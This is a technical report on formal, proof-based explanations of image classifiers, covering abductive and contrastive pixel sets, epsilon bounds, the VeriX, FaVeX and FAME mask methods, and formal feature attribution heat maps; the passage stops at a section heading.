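# Heat maps of formal explanations for image classifiers

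## What a formal explanation of an image classification is

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one class from a fixed list, such as "3" or "7" for a handwritten digit. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose numerical weights don't directly show why an image got a particular class. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such decisions after they are made. For images, the explanation is usually a picture with the pixels that mattered highlighted in colour.

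A formal explanation of an image classification is a set of pixels with a proof, derived from the classifier itself, that these pixels are enough to determine the class, or that changing them is enough to change it. The proof covers every image in a stated range, whereas most other methods test only a sample of images. A heat map shows one number per pixel as a colour. In a formal heat map, the numbers are computed from these sets, usually by counting how many of them contain each pixel.

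### The classifier as a function

A formal explanation depends only on how the classifier's outputs relate to its inputs. An image has *m* pixels, numbered from 1 to *m*, and each pixel *i* takes values from some range, such as 0 to 255 for a grey pixel. F is the set of all images that can be formed this way, and K is the set of classes. The classifier is a function κ that assigns one class in K to every image in F. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so F is enormous, and nearly all the images in it look like static.

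An explanation concerns one image, *v*, and the class *c* = κ(*v*) that the classifier gives it, whether or not that class is correct. For example, *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), a system for explaining neural networks, computes an explanation for whatever class the network returns.

A toy classifier makes the definitions easy to check by hand. Its input is a row of five pixels, p1 to p5, each black or white, so there are 32 possible images. It returns "yes" when p1 is white and either p2 is white or both p3 and p4 are white. The color of p5 has no effect. The image to explain is the all-white row, which gets a "yes".

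### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

Hold some pixels at the values they have in the image and let the others vary. If no choice of values for the free pixels changes the class, the held pixels form a sufficient set. In symbols, a set X of pixels is sufficient for the class *c* of image *v* when

$$\forall x \in F:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

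which reads: every image that agrees with *v* on the pixels in X has class *c*. The survey by Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, uses the name "weak abductive explanation" for the same thing.

The set of all pixels is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set with no unnecessary pixels, so removing any one of them breaks the guarantee. To check this, it is enough to test each pixel's removal on its own. Adding pixels to a sufficient set never breaks the guarantee, so if removing any one pixel breaks it, removing several does too.

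The all-white row has two AXps, {p1, p2} and {p1, p3, p4}. The table lists them with some sets that fall short.

| Pixels held white | Images that remain possible | Their classes |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 | 8 | all "yes" |
| p1, p3, p4 | 4 | all "yes" |
| p1 | 16 | 10 "yes", 6 "no" |
| p1, p3 | 8 | 6 "yes", 2 "no" |
| p2, p3, p4, p5 | 2 | 1 "yes", 1 "no" |

Ten of the 32 possible sets of pixels are sufficient. Two of these are the AXps, and each of the other eight is an AXp with extra pixels added. {p1, p3, p4} is an AXp even though {p1, p2} is smaller, because an AXp must have no superfluous pixels but need not be the smallest sufficient set.

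An AXp is also specific to the image it explains. If p3 changes to black and the other pixels stay white, the classifier still returns "yes", but {p1, p2} becomes the only AXp.

On real images, an AXp rarely traces the object. Wu and Barrett's team illustrate this with a handwritten "2", whose explanation includes parts of both the white stroke and the black background. The background pixels matter because if those along the left edge could turn white, the network might classify the image as a "0". The explanation will look odd to a viewer who expects the outline of the digit, but it fits the definition.

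The vocabulary varies between papers. "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" are other names for an AXp. *FAME* (2026), on neural networks, applies "abductive explanation" to any sufficient set, minimal or not. More confusingly, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses a different test for sufficiency, in which pixels are sufficient if they re-create the original class by themselves. For example, if a classifier returns "yes" when p1 is white and p5 is black, and only p1 is white in the image, then p1 alone re-creates the "yes" on a black background. But {p1} is not sufficient in the formal sense, because turning p5 white gives a "no".

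### Contrastive explanations and the duality

The opposite question is what would have to change for the class to change. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a set of pixels whose change alone can alter the class, and from which no pixel can go without losing that power. The first half of the definition, for a set Y, is

$$\exists x \in F:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

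so some image that agrees with *v* everywhere outside Y has another class. One altered image is enough here, whereas a sufficient set needs a guarantee over all of them.

In the five-pixel example, the CXps are {p1}, {p2, p3} and {p2, p4}. Blackening p1 changes the answer to "no", and so does blackening p2 along with either p3 or p4. Blackening p2 alone is not enough, because p3 and p4 together still produce a "yes".

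In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues computed CXps for a model that sorts genuine MNIST digits from computer-generated fakes. For one genuine "6", they found many single-pixel CXps, often at the edge of the image, far from the digit. According to the paper, the generator tends to leave a few grey pixels along the edges, and the model had learned to treat grey there as a sign of a fake.

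The same paper proves that the two kinds of explanation determine each other. A set *hits* a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each set in the collection, and it is a minimal hitting set if it stops doing so when any member is removed. The AXps of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa.

If a set of held pixels contains no pixel from some CXp, then every pixel of that CXp is free, so the class can change and the held set is not sufficient. If the held set contains at least one pixel from every CXp, then the free pixels contain no complete CXp, so changing them cannot change the class and the held set is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same reasoning shows that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient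 sets.

In the example, a set that hits {p1}, {p2, p3} and {p2, p4} must contain p1. To hit the other two sets, it also needs either p2 or both p3 and p4, so the two AXps are {p1, p2} and {p1, p3, p4}. Conversely, a set can hit both AXps with p1 alone, or with p2 and either p3 or p4, which gives the three CXps.

Marques-Silva traces the result to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, where the sets contain components that may have broken. The result implies that a pixel occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp, so p5 is missing from both lists. It also means that a program that has found all the CXps can work out all the AXps without running the classifier again.

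The duality holds for CXps that change the class to any other class. When there are more than two classes, someone may want to know why a digit was classified as "3" and not specifically as "5". Ignatiev and Narodytska's team show how to compute this more targeted explanation, but the duality does not extend to it.

### Limiting the changes to epsilon

So far, a free pixel could take any value. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) point out in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* that the guarantee then has to cover combinations of values that never appear in practice, which makes the explanations long. For a photograph, most of those combinations are noise.

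The usual remedy is to let free pixels move only a little. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, add a distance to the definition. A set X is sufficient within epsilon when

$$\forall x \in F:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i) \wedge \lVert x - v \rVert \le \varepsilon\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

The CXp gets the same extra condition, and the duality still holds if both lists use the same epsilon. Distance can be measured in several ways. If it is the largest change to any one pixel, epsilon limits how much each free pixel may change. When epsilon is given as a fraction of the full brightness range, a value of 0.1 lets a pixel on the 0-to-255 scale change by about 25 levels. Recent work on neural networks, such as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *FAME*, builds on definitions of this kind. These definitions suit a verifier,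 a program that tries to prove that a network's prediction is stable under a given set of changes.

An explanation can be empty if epsilon is too small. Suppose the five pixels of the example could take any brightness from 0 to 1 and counted as white from 0.5 upwards. With epsilon at 0.4, no pixel of the all-white row can fall below 0.6, so the answer stays "yes". The only AXp is then the empty set, and there are no CXps. With epsilon at 0.6, the example has the same two AXps and three CXps as before. Wu and colleagues advise using a larger epsilon when the explanation is empty. They also note that if a change to any single pixel can flip the class, the explanation is the entire image.

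Between the extremes, a larger epsilon only adds ways of changing the class, so a set that is sufficient at a large epsilon is sufficient at every smaller one. The minimal sets, however, can change in size and number. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example that amounts to two pixels, *a* and *b*, both at full brightness 1. The class changes if both drop to 0.5, or if either one drops to 0 while the other stays at 1. With epsilon at 0.5, the class changes only if both pixels are dimmed, so the one CXp is {*a*, *b*} and there are two AXps, {*a*} and {*b*}. With epsilon at 1, dimming either pixel to 0 is enough, so the CXps are {*a*} and {*b*} and the only AXp is {*a*, *b*}. The number of AXps falls from two to one in this example, which contradicts a statement elsewhere in the paper that it never falls as epsilon grows. Anyone comparing two maps of the same image should check that they share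 an epsilon.

### Where the idea came from

Marques-Silva's survey traces the field to two research teams that worked independently. The first, Shih, Choi and Darwiche, studied classifiers built on probability tables in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). They converted the classifier into a decision diagram that gives the same answer on every input, and read the explanations off the diagram. They called these prime-implicant explanations, after the term in logic for a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a formula is true. However, the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) extends this work to more than two classes.

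The second team, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, brought the idea to neural networks in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018, published at the AAAI conference in 2019). They treated explanation as abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. The observation is the class, and the hypotheses are statements such as "pixel 12 is white". Instead of a decision diagram, the method needs only a description of the network as a set of constraints and a solver that can tell whether some of the hypotheses are enough to entail the class.

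Ignatiev and colleagues used MNIST digits and tiny networks, each with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and trained to tell two digits apart. Free pixels could take any value. The AXps contained about 64% of the pixels on average, or some 500 out of 784. The work was a proof of concept, and it also showed that an unrestricted AXp may do little to narrow an image down.

Both teams tested their classifiers on the same US congressman's record of 16 votes, which the classifiers had to label Republican or Democrat. Shih's team found that the shortest explanations of the label "Republican" used nine votes. The abduction team trained four neural networks on the same data and got explanations of three to five votes. A formal explanation describes the model that made the prediction, so another model that gives the same answer may have quite different explanations.

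### Why one prediction has so many explanations

Shih and colleagues counted 30 explanations for that one voting record, which has only 16 yes-or-no features. Counts vary widely between models. In 2020, Ignatiev and Narodytska's team listed every AXp for tree-based models on six tabular datasets, and the average per record ranged from fewer than two on one dataset to 59 on another.

Images have far more features, and the possible number of AXps grows very fast with the number of features. For example, if a classifier returns "yes" when at least half the pixels are white, then any half of the pixels in an all-white image is an AXp. There are 184,756 such AXps for an image of 20 pixels, and for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit the count has 235 digits. Real classifiers are less symmetrical and may have far fewer AXps, but the number still multiplies wherever one group of pixels can replace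 another, as p3 and p4 can replace p2. The abduction paper mentions "myriads of possible explanations" for a single digit and shows three quite different ones for the same "1", obtained just by trying to drop the pixels in a different order.

All three pictures are correct, and none is more the reason than the others. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) lists the exponential number of explanations among the problems with the existing definitions. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) accepts that a set of pixels is a correct explanation but calls its interpretability "questionable", and proposes explaining with learned visual concepts instead. Methods that stay with pixels can either show a single AXp as a mask, chosen by some rule about which pixels to keep, or summarise many AXps in one picture. Yu and colleagues do the second,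 because a user faced with several AXps cannot know which to rely on. They score each pixel by how often it occurs in them.

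## Computing one explanation and showing it as a mask

A mask, the simplest picture of a formal explanation, colours the pixels of one explanation and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A program can find one AXp without listing the others, usually by a version of the deletion method. Deletion starts with every pixel fixed at its value in the image and tries to free the pixels one at a time. Wu and colleagues built VeriX on this method.

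### The deletion procedure

VeriX puts the pixels in some order and goes through them once. For each pixel, it takes these steps:

1. VeriX lets the pixel vary within the allowed changes, along with every pixel it has already freed. All other pixels keep their original values.
2. The verifier looks for an image of this form that has a different class.
3. If the verifier proves that no such image exists, the pixel stays free from then on.
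4. If the verifier finds such an image, VeriX holds the pixel at its original value for good and saves the image as a counterexample.

The pixels still held at the end are the explanation. They are sufficient because the verifier has proved that the class stays the same when all the other pixels vary together. They are also minimal, even though the procedure tests each pixel only once. The set of free pixels never shrinks, so if freeing a pixel could change the class when it was tested, freeing it could still change the class at the end.

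The table shows the procedure applied to the row of five white pixels, once from left to right and once from right to left. The classifier returns "yes" when p1 is white and either p2 is white or both p3 and p4 are. Free pixels may be black or white.

| Turn | Left to right: pixels that vary | Outcome | Right to left: pixels that vary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | can become "no", hold p1 | p5 | always "yes", free p5 |
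| 2 | p2 | always "yes", free p2 | p5, p4 | always "yes", free p4 |
| 3 | p2, p3 | can become "no", hold p3 | p5, p4, p3 | always "yes", free p3 |
| 4 | p2, p4 | can become "no", hold p4 | p5, p4, p3, p2 | can become "no", hold p2 |
| 5 | p2, p5 | always "yes", free p5 | p5, p4, p3, p1 | can become "no", hold p1 |

When the procedure tests the pixels from left to right, the mask colours p1, p3 and p4. From right to left, it colours p1 and p2. Both masks are correct, and which one appears depends on the position of p2. If p2 comes before both p3 and p4, the procedure frees it and then has to hold the other two. That happens in a third of the 120 orders. In general, pixels near the start of the order are easier to free, and the procedure will return any AXp whose pixels come last.

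The procedure also produces one counterexample for each held pixel. In the left-to-right run, these are the row with p1 black, the row with p2 and p3 black, and the row with p2 and p4 black. They require no extra computation and are useful later for colouring the mask.

Explaining an MNIST digit takes 784 checks, one per pixel, and a single check can be slow. Most of the networks in this field use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Checking such a network exactly is NP-complete, and in practice the time can rise steeply with the number of units. In Wu and colleagues' tests with an epsilon of 3%, one explanation took under three minutes on a small MNIST network and about 83 minutes on a convolutional one, which scans the image with small filters.

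### Choosing the order

VeriX tries to free the least influential pixels first. To rank them, it changes each pixel on its own and records how much the network's confidence in the predicted class falls. This drop is the pixel's sensitivity. For photographs of traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, VeriX sets each pixel to zero. That would not change the black background of an MNIST digit, so for MNIST it reverses each pixel's brightness.

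Wu and colleagues compared this order with random ones. They also compared a verifier that can in principle settle every query with a faster one that sometimes can't. The table gives the average number of pixels in the explanation and the average time per image. Epsilon was 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB.

| Order and verifier | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, complete | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 357.0 pixels, 854 s |
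| Random, complete | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 383.5 pixels, 814 s |
| Sensitivity, incomplete | 330.8 pixels, 106 s | 385.2 pixels, 858 s |
| Random, incomplete | 467.4 pixels, 100 s | 400.2 pixels, 816 s |

With the complete verifier, the sensitivity order made explanations 39% smaller than random orders did on MNIST, but only 7% smaller on GTSRB. The team also tried 100 random orders on each of ten MNIST digits, and the sensitivity order nearly always gave a smaller explanation than any of them.

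Sensitivity misses pixels that matter only in combination, however, because it is measured by changing one pixel at a time. In the five-pixel example, only p1 can change the answer by itself, so p2 to p5 tie at zero, even though p2, p3 and p4 matter and p5 never does. If the program breaks the tie from left to right, it tests p2 first and ends up with the larger of the two explanations.

VeriX's test change also doesn't depend on epsilon. A pixel may matter a lot when it goes fully black but very little when it can change by only 1%. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) fixes this with a successor called VeriX+. For each pixel, VeriX+ computes a guaranteed lower limit on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies within epsilon, then tries to free the pixels with the highest limits first.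 On a convolutional GTSRB network with an epsilon of 1%, the new order cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356. It made little difference on MNIST, where the team suspects the earlier explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with their own software and found a similar gap. On a small GTSRB network, explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s. A reader comparing two published masks could easily mistake a difference of that size for a difference between the networks.

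The guarantee holds for both the large mask and the small one, but it usually covers more images with the small one, as it does with {p1, p2} in the five-pixel example. Wu and colleagues suggest using mask size as a rough guide to how far to trust an explanation, because the smaller masks in their experiments looked more sensible. This is weak evidence, since a network may rely on pixels that make no sense to a person.

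### When the verifier gives up

A verifier is sound if it declares a class stable only when that is true, and complete if it can also prove stability in every case where it holds. An unsound verifier could make the explanation insufficient by causing VeriX to free a pixel that matters. If the verifier is sound but incomplete, VeriX keeps a pixel fixed whenever the verifier can't settle the query, so the final set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary pixels.

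The incomplete verifier in the table is DeepPoly, which works by bound propagation. It starts from the range each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores. Each range is a little too wide, and the excess builds up. If the predicted class's score stays above every other class's score even with these wide ranges, the predicted class cannot change. If the ranges overlap, it may or may not be able to change.

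On MNIST, DeepPoly increased the average explanation from 181 pixels to 331, or from 23% of the image to 42%. On GTSRB it added only 28 pixels. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to epsilon, which was 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB. At 0.5% the ranges stay narrow and bound propagation is often enough, but at 5% the verifier often needs an exact search.

Complete verifiers can also fail to return an answer in practice, because they run with a time limit. VeriX allows 300 seconds per check. A time-out has the same effect as an "unknown" from an incomplete verifier, and in a plain mask the pixel looks the same as one with a counterexample. A large mask can therefore mean that the network depends on many pixels, that epsilon is large, that the pixels were checked in a poor order, or that the verifier ran out of time. Readers can't distinguish these causes by looking at the mask, so the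 caption should give the epsilon, the order, the verifier, the time limit and the number of pixels that timed out.

VeriX+ saves time by testing pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a run of consecutive pixels can vary together, VeriX+ leaves them all out of the explanation after one check. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries again. With a complete verifier, the mask is the same as when pixels are tested one by one, since pixels that can all vary together would also have passed individually. On a convolutional MNIST network, the average time fell from 439 seconds to 46 with no change in explanation size. VeriX+ also checks the most likely rival classes first, because a pixel must stay in the explanation if even one rival can overtake the predicted class. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, extends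 the method to transformers.

### Ways to colour the mask

The plain version shows the held pixels in one colour, as Wu and colleagues do by drawing them in green over the image. On traffic signs, the green pixels mostly cover the contents of the sign, such as the arrow for "keep right" or the number in a speed limit. For "road work" and "no passing", whose symbols are irregular dark shapes, the green pixels cover the white background inside the sign. MNIST masks are more scattered, especially for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The scatter is partly due to the network's design, and masks from convolutional networks tend to be more compact.

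The number of coloured pixels can also help identify wrong predictions. With VeriX+, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for digits that a small MNIST network classified correctly and 399 for digits it got wrong. A simple classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence told right predictions from wrong ones 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB. The tests used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so guessing would score about 50%. An unusually large mask is therefore a reason to double-check the prediction, if the masks it is compared with were computed with the same settings.

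#### Colouring by rival class

Each held pixel comes with a counterexample, and VeriX uses the counterexample's class to show which rival class the pixel helps to rule out. For a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues draw the mask three times, once each for the rival classes "8", "5" and "2", and mark in yellow the pixels whose counterexamples have that class.

The colour reflects only the one counterexample that the verifier found, so a pixel marked "8" may also help to rule out a "3". VeriX+ tries the rival classes from most to least likely and stops at the first counterexample, so most pixels will tend to get the runner-up's colour. The counterexample also changes other free pixels, so changing the marked pixel alone may not produce an "8".

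#### Colouring by epsilon

A mask made at a single epsilon doesn't show how close each pixel was to switching between free and held. VeriX can combine masks made at different epsilons into one picture, where the colour shows the epsilon at which each pixel stops being free. In Wu and colleagues' example, a handwritten "0", deep blue pixels are free even at an epsilon of 100%, light blue pixels are free up to about 10%, and light yellow pixels are free up to 5%. Bright yellow pixels are still in the explanation at 5%, but at 1% every pixel is free and the explanation is empty. The outline of the "0" is visible in the pattern.

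The guarantee applies to groups of pixels, so a pixel's colour doesn't show its individual tolerance. At 10%, the proof covers images in which all the blue pixels move by up to 10%, but not an image in which the deep blue pixels move by 100% while the light blue ones move by 10%.

The map's colours are correct only if a pixel that is free at one epsilon is also free at every smaller one. Those pixels can all stay free, but a fresh run of the deletion procedure at a smaller epsilon may free a different set. Suppose that two pixels, *s* and *t*, both have brightness 1, that the class changes if *s* drops to 0 or if both drop to 0.5, and that the procedure tests *s* first.

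- With epsilon at 1, *s* can change the class alone, so the program holds *s* and frees *t*.
- With epsilon at 0.5, *s* can't change the class alone, so the program frees *s* and has to hold *t*.

Pixel *t* is free at the larger epsilon but held fixed at the smaller one, so no single colour can represent it. Starting at the largest epsilon and beginning each later run with the pixels already free solves this.

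#### The sensitivity map is not a proved result

The VeriX paper also prints sensitivity heat maps next to its masks. These show only the scores that VeriX uses to order the pixels and are not backed by proof, although they resemble the formal heat maps this report covers. Misleading scores may make the mask larger than necessary, but it is still correct because the verifier checks every pixel that VeriX frees. Anyone who reuses the heat maps should label them as heuristic.

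### FaVeX: a separate colour for unknown pixels

On large networks, time-outs largely determine the mask. De Palma and colleagues computed standard explanations for a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per check. The verifier ran for hours on each image and found no counterexamples, so every coloured pixel was in the mask because a check had timed out.

Their system, FaVeX, sorts the pixels into three classes:

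- **Invariant:** the verifier proved that the class is stable when this pixel varies along with the other invariant pixels. FaVeX leaves these uncoloured.
- **Counterfactual:** the verifier found a counterexample. These are yellow.
- **Unknown:** the verifier ran out of time. These are blue.

The yellow and blue pixels together form a sufficient set, so the guarantee is the same as for an ordinary mask. Each yellow pixel has a concrete counterexample, while a blue pixel may be included only because the check was too hard. If the verifier settles every query, no pixels are blue and the yellow pixels form an ordinary AXp.

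FaVeX also lets a pixel keep varying after its check times out, whereas VeriX holds it at its original value in all later checks. Letting it vary gives the verifier more inputs among which to find counterexamples for the pixels that follow. De Palma and colleagues show the effect on a small network with nine inputs, *x*1 to *x*9, trained on medical data about breast tumours.

| Input | Standard procedure | FaVeX |
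|---|---|---|
| *x*1 to *x*5 | proved invariant | proved invariant |
| *x*6 | counterexample, held | counterexample, yellow |
| *x*7 | time-out, held | time-out, blue, keeps varying |
| *x*8 | proved invariant | counterexample, yellow |
| *x*9 | time-out, held | counterexample, yellow |

The standard explanation is {*x*6, *x*7, *x*9}, but it does not show that two of the three inputs are time-outs. FaVeX returns {*x*6, *x*7, *x*8, *x*9} and has a counterexample for every input except *x*7. This is a clear gain for *x*9, which was unresolved and now has a definite answer.

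FaVeX's explanation includes *x*8 unnecessarily. The counterexample for *x*8 may depend on changing *x*7 as well, but *x*7 is part of the explanation and therefore fixed, and the standard procedure proved that *x*8 can safely vary while *x*7 is fixed. Yellow therefore means that a pixel can change the class when blue pixels are also allowed to change, which is a weaker claim than membership in an AXp. The example also breaks a condition in the paper's own definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to add any coloured input to the invariant ones. A second pass that holds the blue inputs fixed and retests the yellow ones would free *x*8.

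There are few extra pixels in practice. The table compares the two definitions on two convolutional networks, CNN-3 with about 25,000 ReLUs and CNN-7 with about 230,000. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. All figures are averages per image.

| Network and images | Standard mask | Time | FaVeX yellow | FaVeX blue | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 248 pixels | 45 min | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
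| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 461 pixels | 150 min | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 452 pixels | 239 min | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 731 pixels | 425 min | 467 | 266 | 109 min |

The standard masks contain no counterexamples in any of the four rows. FaVeX's masks are less than 3% larger, and between 45% and 64% of their pixels have a counterexample. The CNN-7 averages cover only three images each, so the exact numbers could easily shift, but the difference between no counterexamples and hundreds would probably remain.

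Part of the speed comes from the new definition, since finding a counterexample quickly avoids a full minute of waiting. FaVeX also saves time by testing pixels in batches until the first single pixel fails, then one by one, because long runs of free pixels are rare after that point. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the image that came closest to changing the class in the previous check and varies only the new pixel. It can also reuse parts of earlier proofs, although this helped only on small networks.

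The search for counterexamples affects the colours as well as the time. On MNIST with CNN-7, testing pixels one by one without these tricks gave 142 yellow pixels and 315 blue ones, compared with FaVeX's 207 and 249, for almost the same total. Whether a pixel is blue therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit, and a better search can turn a blue pixel yellow. The order in which pixels are tested also affects the colours. On CIFAR-10 with CNN-3, VeriX+'s order gave 262 yellow pixels, 52 more than FaVeX's order, in a mask of nearly the same size.

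De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that about an hour per image is slow for networks that are small by industry standards. Both CNNs had also been specially trained to be easier to verify, and ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder.

### FAME: freeing pixels without a fixed order

All the methods so far need an order for the pixels before they start, and a good order puts the unimportant ones first. *FAME* points out that this is circular, because the purpose of the explanation is to find out which pixels are unimportant. Its method frees many pixels at once, selecting them as it runs.

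Testing each pixel separately and freeing all that pass would not work. In the five-pixel example, p2 and p3 would each pass, but freeing both lets the answer become "no". FAME therefore uses bound propagation to test the joint effect of freeing several pixels.

For each rival class *i*, the verifier computes an upper limit on how far the rival's score can rise above that of the predicted class *c*. The limit has a simple form: a starting value *b*ᵢ, plus a separate contribution *c*ᵢⱼ for each pixel *j* that varies. For a set *A* of pixels, FAME computes

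$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i \neq c}\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}\Big)$$

If the result is zero or less, no rival class can overtake the predicted class, and FAME can free every pixel in *A* together. The starting value *b*ᵢ is negative when the predicted class has a secure lead over rival *i*, so the free pixels' contributions for that rival can total at most −*b*ᵢ.

Finding the largest set that stays within all the budgets is a knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly for many classes. FAME uses a greedy rule instead. For each pixel, it looks at the largest share of any one budget that the pixel would use, and it picks the pixel for which this share is smallest. The paper gives an example with two rivals, whose budgets are 10 and 20, and three pixels:

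| Pixel | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *j*1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| *j*2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| *j*3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees *j*3 first and then *j*1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing *j*2 as well would bring rival 1's total to 12, over its budget of 10, so *j*2 stays held.

The limits are very loose if every pixel may vary at once. FAME therefore computes them for images in which at most *m* pixels change, and frees at most *m* pixels in that round. It then recomputes the limits with those pixels free and at most *m* others changing, and repeats this until it can't free any more. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually. The result is minimal only relative to this verifier, and a stronger verifier might free more pixels. FAME can pass the remaining pixels to VeriX+ with an exact verifier to get a true AXp.

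The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks, with an epsilon of 5% for MNIST and 1% for GTSRB.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
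| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks, by up to 25 times. Its explanations were smaller on all but the fully connected GTSRB network, although the paper describes the reduction in size as consistent. On that network, FAME's explanations also had 243 pixels after one round but 333 after repeated rounds, which is odd because further rounds should only free more pixels and so make the explanation smaller.

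FAME's explanations can be smaller than VeriX+'s, even though VeriX+'s contain no superfluous pixels, because an AXp need not be the smallest sufficient set. In the five-pixel example, {p1, p2, p5} contains a superfluous pixel and is still no larger than the AXp {p1, p3, p4}. A method that stops before removing every superfluous pixel can therefore return a smaller explanation than one that reaches an AXp, if the pixels it keeps contain a smaller AXp.

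The paper's hardest test is a residual network, which has shortcuts that let signals skip layers, on CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on every attempt. With an epsilon of 2/255, or just under 1%, a single round of FAME freed between five and six pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image, so most of the benefit came from recomputing the limits. The complete method, which adds final tests of single pixels, freed an average of only 241. The final tests can't remove pixels from the free set, so the two averages presumably cover different images. With 241 pixels free, the mask colours about three quarters of the picture. It comes with a valid guarantee, which exact methods could not produce for this network, but it does little to show where in the image the evidence lies.

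## Scoring each pixel by counting explanations

A mask shows a single explanation, and testing the pixels in another order may give another mask. A score that takes every explanation into account does not depend on the order. Yu and colleagues introduced the simplest such score, which is the share of all AXps that contain the pixel.

### Formal feature attribution

If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all AXps of a prediction, the formal feature attribution (FFA) of pixel *i* is

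$$\mathrm{FFA}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

The all-white row of five pixels has two AXps, {p1, p2} and {p1, p3, p4}. Pixel p1 is in both and scores 1. Pixels p2, p3 and p4 are each in one and score 1/2, and p5 is in neither and scores 0.

A score of 0 means the pixel is irrelevant, and a score of 1 means no set of other pixels can guarantee the class. In between, FFA is the chance that an AXp picked uniformly at random contains the pixel. Yu and colleagues see this as a strength because even a non-expert can understand a percentage of explanations.

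A pixel's score depends on the allowed changes, because they determine the AXps. In the earlier two-pixel example, raising epsilon from 0.5 to 1 replaces the AXps {*a*} and {*b*} with the single AXp {*a*, *b*}, so each pixel's score rises from 1/2 to 1. If epsilon is so small that the only AXp is the empty set, every pixel scores 0 and the map is blank.

An exact FFA needs the full list of AXps, which can take a very long time to compile. The method in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) uses the duality to list AXps and CXps together and can stop early with an estimate.

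### Weighting explanations by size

FFA gives p2 and p3 the same score, although p2 needs only p1 to guarantee the "yes" and p3 needs both p1 and p4. Yu and colleagues accept this as a fair criticism. A pixel that occurs in many AXps of size 2 arguably matters more than one that occurs in just as many AXps of size 10. Their weighted FFA therefore gives each AXp one point to divide equally among its pixels, and averages the results:

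$$\mathrm{WFFA}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{X \in \mathbb{A},\, i \in X} \frac{1}{|X|}$$

In the example, {p1, p2} gives 1/2 to each of its pixels and {p1, p3, p4} gives 1/3 to each. Averaging over the two AXps, p1 gets (1/2 + 1/3)/2 = 5/12, p2 gets 1/4, p3 and p4 get 1/6 each, and p5 gets 0.

The weighted scores add up to 1, and the plain scores add up to the average size of an AXp, which is 2.5 here. The difference is much larger on real images, so maps of the two scores can't share a colour scale. If every AXp of an MNIST digit had 181 pixels, the average for VeriX's explanations, the mean FFA over all 784 pixels would be 0.23 and the mean weighted FFA would be 0.0013.

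Weighting changes the ranking of the pixels only if the AXps differ in size. If they all have the same size, weighting divides every score by the same number, so the map looks the same once its colours are rescaled.

### Counting contrastive explanations instead

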